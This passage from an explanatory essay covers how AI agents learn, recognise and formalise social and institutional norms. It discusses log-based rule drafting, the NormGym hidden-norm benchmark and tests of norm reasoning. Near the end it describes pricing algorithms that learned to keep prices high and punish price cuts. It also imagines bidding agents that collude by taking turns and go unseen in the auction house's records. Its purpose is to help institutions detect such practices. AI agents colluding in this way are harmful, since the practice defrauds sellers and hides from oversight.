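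Linking a norm to logged events lets a monitoring program decide whether a violation has occurred without interpreting words like "promptly" or "reasonable". It can also shift the norms towards what is logged. No log records whether a seller described an item honestly, so a drafting system restricted to existing records might instead require sellers to upload a photograph, a rule that is easy to verify but does not forbid lying. The auction house should keep the duty of honesty, mark it for human judgement, and consider collecting new evidence, such as buyers' complaints. It should also check the description of its records before generating any rules. When Kong and colleagues put mistakes into such a description, quality fell by 9.7 points, compared with 2.1 points when they added irrelevant material.

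### Learning an unwritten norm

Where no text states the norms, an agent has to learn them from other agents. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this. A newcomer enters a simulated café, library or other public place, where six to ten agents move around a grid. The newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has one hidden norm, and any agent that breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see for one turn.

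Each norm assigns 1 to a permitted move and 0 to a violation, and the sanction is 1 minus that value. The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a penalty for each sanction. A forbidden move is still physically possible, so the newcomer cannot discover the norm by seeing which moves the software blocks.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. After each one, it writes down what it believes the norm to be. It then keeps its final belief and plays new rounds, some in the same layout and some in a different one. It succeeds only if it completes the whole task without a single violation, and the shortest route always breaks the norm. The 50 norms belong to four families. These are the success rates in the familiar layout:

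| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Sit only in the bottom-left area | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| Allocation | 11 | Leave by the door assigned to your shirt colour | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
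| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

Most of the difficulty is in learning the norm. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm in advance, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in an unfamiliar layout (51.3%) as in the familiar one, so it had usually learned something more general than a safe route through one room. People reached 88%, but that figure is based on the best performance for each of 25 norms, not an average.

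The norms in NormGym are deliberately arbitrary. A language model's training data covers queues and litter bins, so if the hidden norm were "wait your turn", success might only show that the model had learned that norm in training. Its training gives it no reason to expect a zigzag queue. Real communities also enforce rules with no obvious purpose, such as what to wear on one's head. But a newcomer to a care home can guess many of its norms from their purpose, for instance that nobody should block a wheelchair, and this is impossible in NormGym. In other ways NormGym is easier than real life, because the norm never changes and every violation brings an immediate, visible sanction.

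The models made poor use of what they could see. Their beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves over the next 56 steps without being sanctioned, but the model revised this belief only after it received a sanction itself.

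In NormGym, a single unpunished move disproves a belief that such moves are forbidden. In an auction house that catches 60% of violations, an unpunished action is weaker evidence, since three violations in a row would go unpunished about 6% of the time (0.4³). Even there, 173 unpunished cases would be enough to disprove the belief. An agent that learns only from its own sanctions has to default before it finds out that winners must pay, which is expensive for the seller.

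Training has helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms and tested it on other norms from the same families. The best training method, which combined choosing permitted moves with judging other agents' moves, raised success from 0% to 13.7%. The trained models still learned almost nothing from watching others.

The red X also solves a problem most observers would face. A newcomer who sees some winners pay 100 by day 3 and others 110 by day 10 cannot tell from the payments whether the extra 10 makes up for a violation or is just the price of paying later. It would need other evidence, such as whether sellers complain on day 4.

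### Recognising violations of familiar norms

Models do much better when the norm is already familiar. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested five models, all now old, on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about knocking before entering, littering, queueing, punctuality and giving up a seat. Each model answered eight questions about every story, such as whether somebody had violated the norm and whether anyone had scolded the offender. Average accuracy was 95% for text and 84% for images. GPT-4o, the best of the five, scored 98.75% and 92.5%.

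The averages make the task look easier than it was. One question is whether a character punishes people who fail to punish offenders, which happens in only one of the six versions of each story. A model that always answered "no" would get that question right 83% of the time. The models did worst on the version where the answer is "yes". This weakness matters for agents that report one another, because a monitor enforcing a rule against ignoring violations must recognise both the original violation and the failure to respond.

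The violation is also easy to see in the stories, whereas an auditor has to know where to look. Suppose she has four files, labelled "winner", "losing bidder", "paid" and "not paid". Each label shows either whether a bidder won or whether the bidder paid, and the file contains the other fact. To find out whether every winner has paid, she must open "winner" and "not paid", because only those two could reveal a violation.

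*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 160 puzzles of this type. Every model did better with rules about what people must do than with arbitrary statements about letters and numbers, and the strongest solved nearly all the puzzles about duties. Weaker models tended to pick items that repeated the rule's words. For duties, Llama 3.3 70B always picked the item that could reveal a violation when its label matched the rule's wording, but only 47.5% of the time when the label did not match. A model with this habit would be better at catching forbidden acts than omissions. Under a rule that winners must pay, for example, it could overlook the file labelled "not paid", which is the one that could reveal a violation.

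### Institutions without a theory of minds

An invented norm in NormGym exists because the experimenters programmed the other agents to follow and enforce it. Anagnou and Salge are interested in norms that language models might develop among themselves, through mechanisms that nobody designed. They therefore reject the older field's definition of emergence, which requires a set share of agents (from 35% to 100%, depending on the study) to adopt a behaviour through a mechanism that the researcher specified.

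They propose three tests that require no knowledge of how the agents work:

1. **Regularity:** does behaviour in the group become more uniform?
2. **Social maintenance:** if the agents can no longer affect what is at stake for one another, does the pattern disappear?
3. **Multiple equilibria:** if the experiment starts again under similar conditions, can the group settle on a different pattern?

A pattern can still pass the second test if it persists in the same community after the enforcement that once maintained it has ended. High-frequency trading firms' investment in speed fails the third test. Each firm invests because its rivals do, but every such market ends up racing towards the fastest speed that technology allows. By contrast, 24 language-model agents that earned points for choosing the same name as their partner settled on different names in different runs, so their convention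 counts as a norm. A later study found that large enough populations always settle on the same name, in which case the convention no longer counts.

This is a reasonable way to look for norms that nobody planned, but a model of an institution need not describe its members' minds. Rule 3 refers to messages, dates, a status and a payment. B has violated it if day 3 ends without payment, whether B is a person, a hand-written program or a language model whose workings nobody understands. The counts-as rules also classify B's message without needing to explain why B sent it.

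The three tests would also give strange results for institutional norms, because they identify patterns that a group maintains, while the auction's model records what its rules require. If most winners stopped paying, there would be no regularity, but rule 3 would still be in force and the log would contain many violations. If every auction house required winners to pay, the rule would fail the third test but still bind B.

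The reply has a limit, because an institution that wants its rules obeyed needs to know what its members respond to. A fine deters only an agent that treats it as a loss. Anagnou and Salge give designers a useful behavioural definition here: an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. The auction house can run the same sales with and without the fine and compare how many winners pay. Anagnou and Salge also sensibly advise measuring what agents do, because a language model may apologise for a violation and then repeat it.

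Their tests can also detect practices that the institution's own records would miss. They cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings, as the third test requires. Bidders could develop a similar practice, taking turns to win at low prices and bidding up the price against anyone who bid out of turn. Every winner would pay on time, and the normative state would show no violations. The auction house would have to discover the practice from the pattern of bids before it could write a rule against it.
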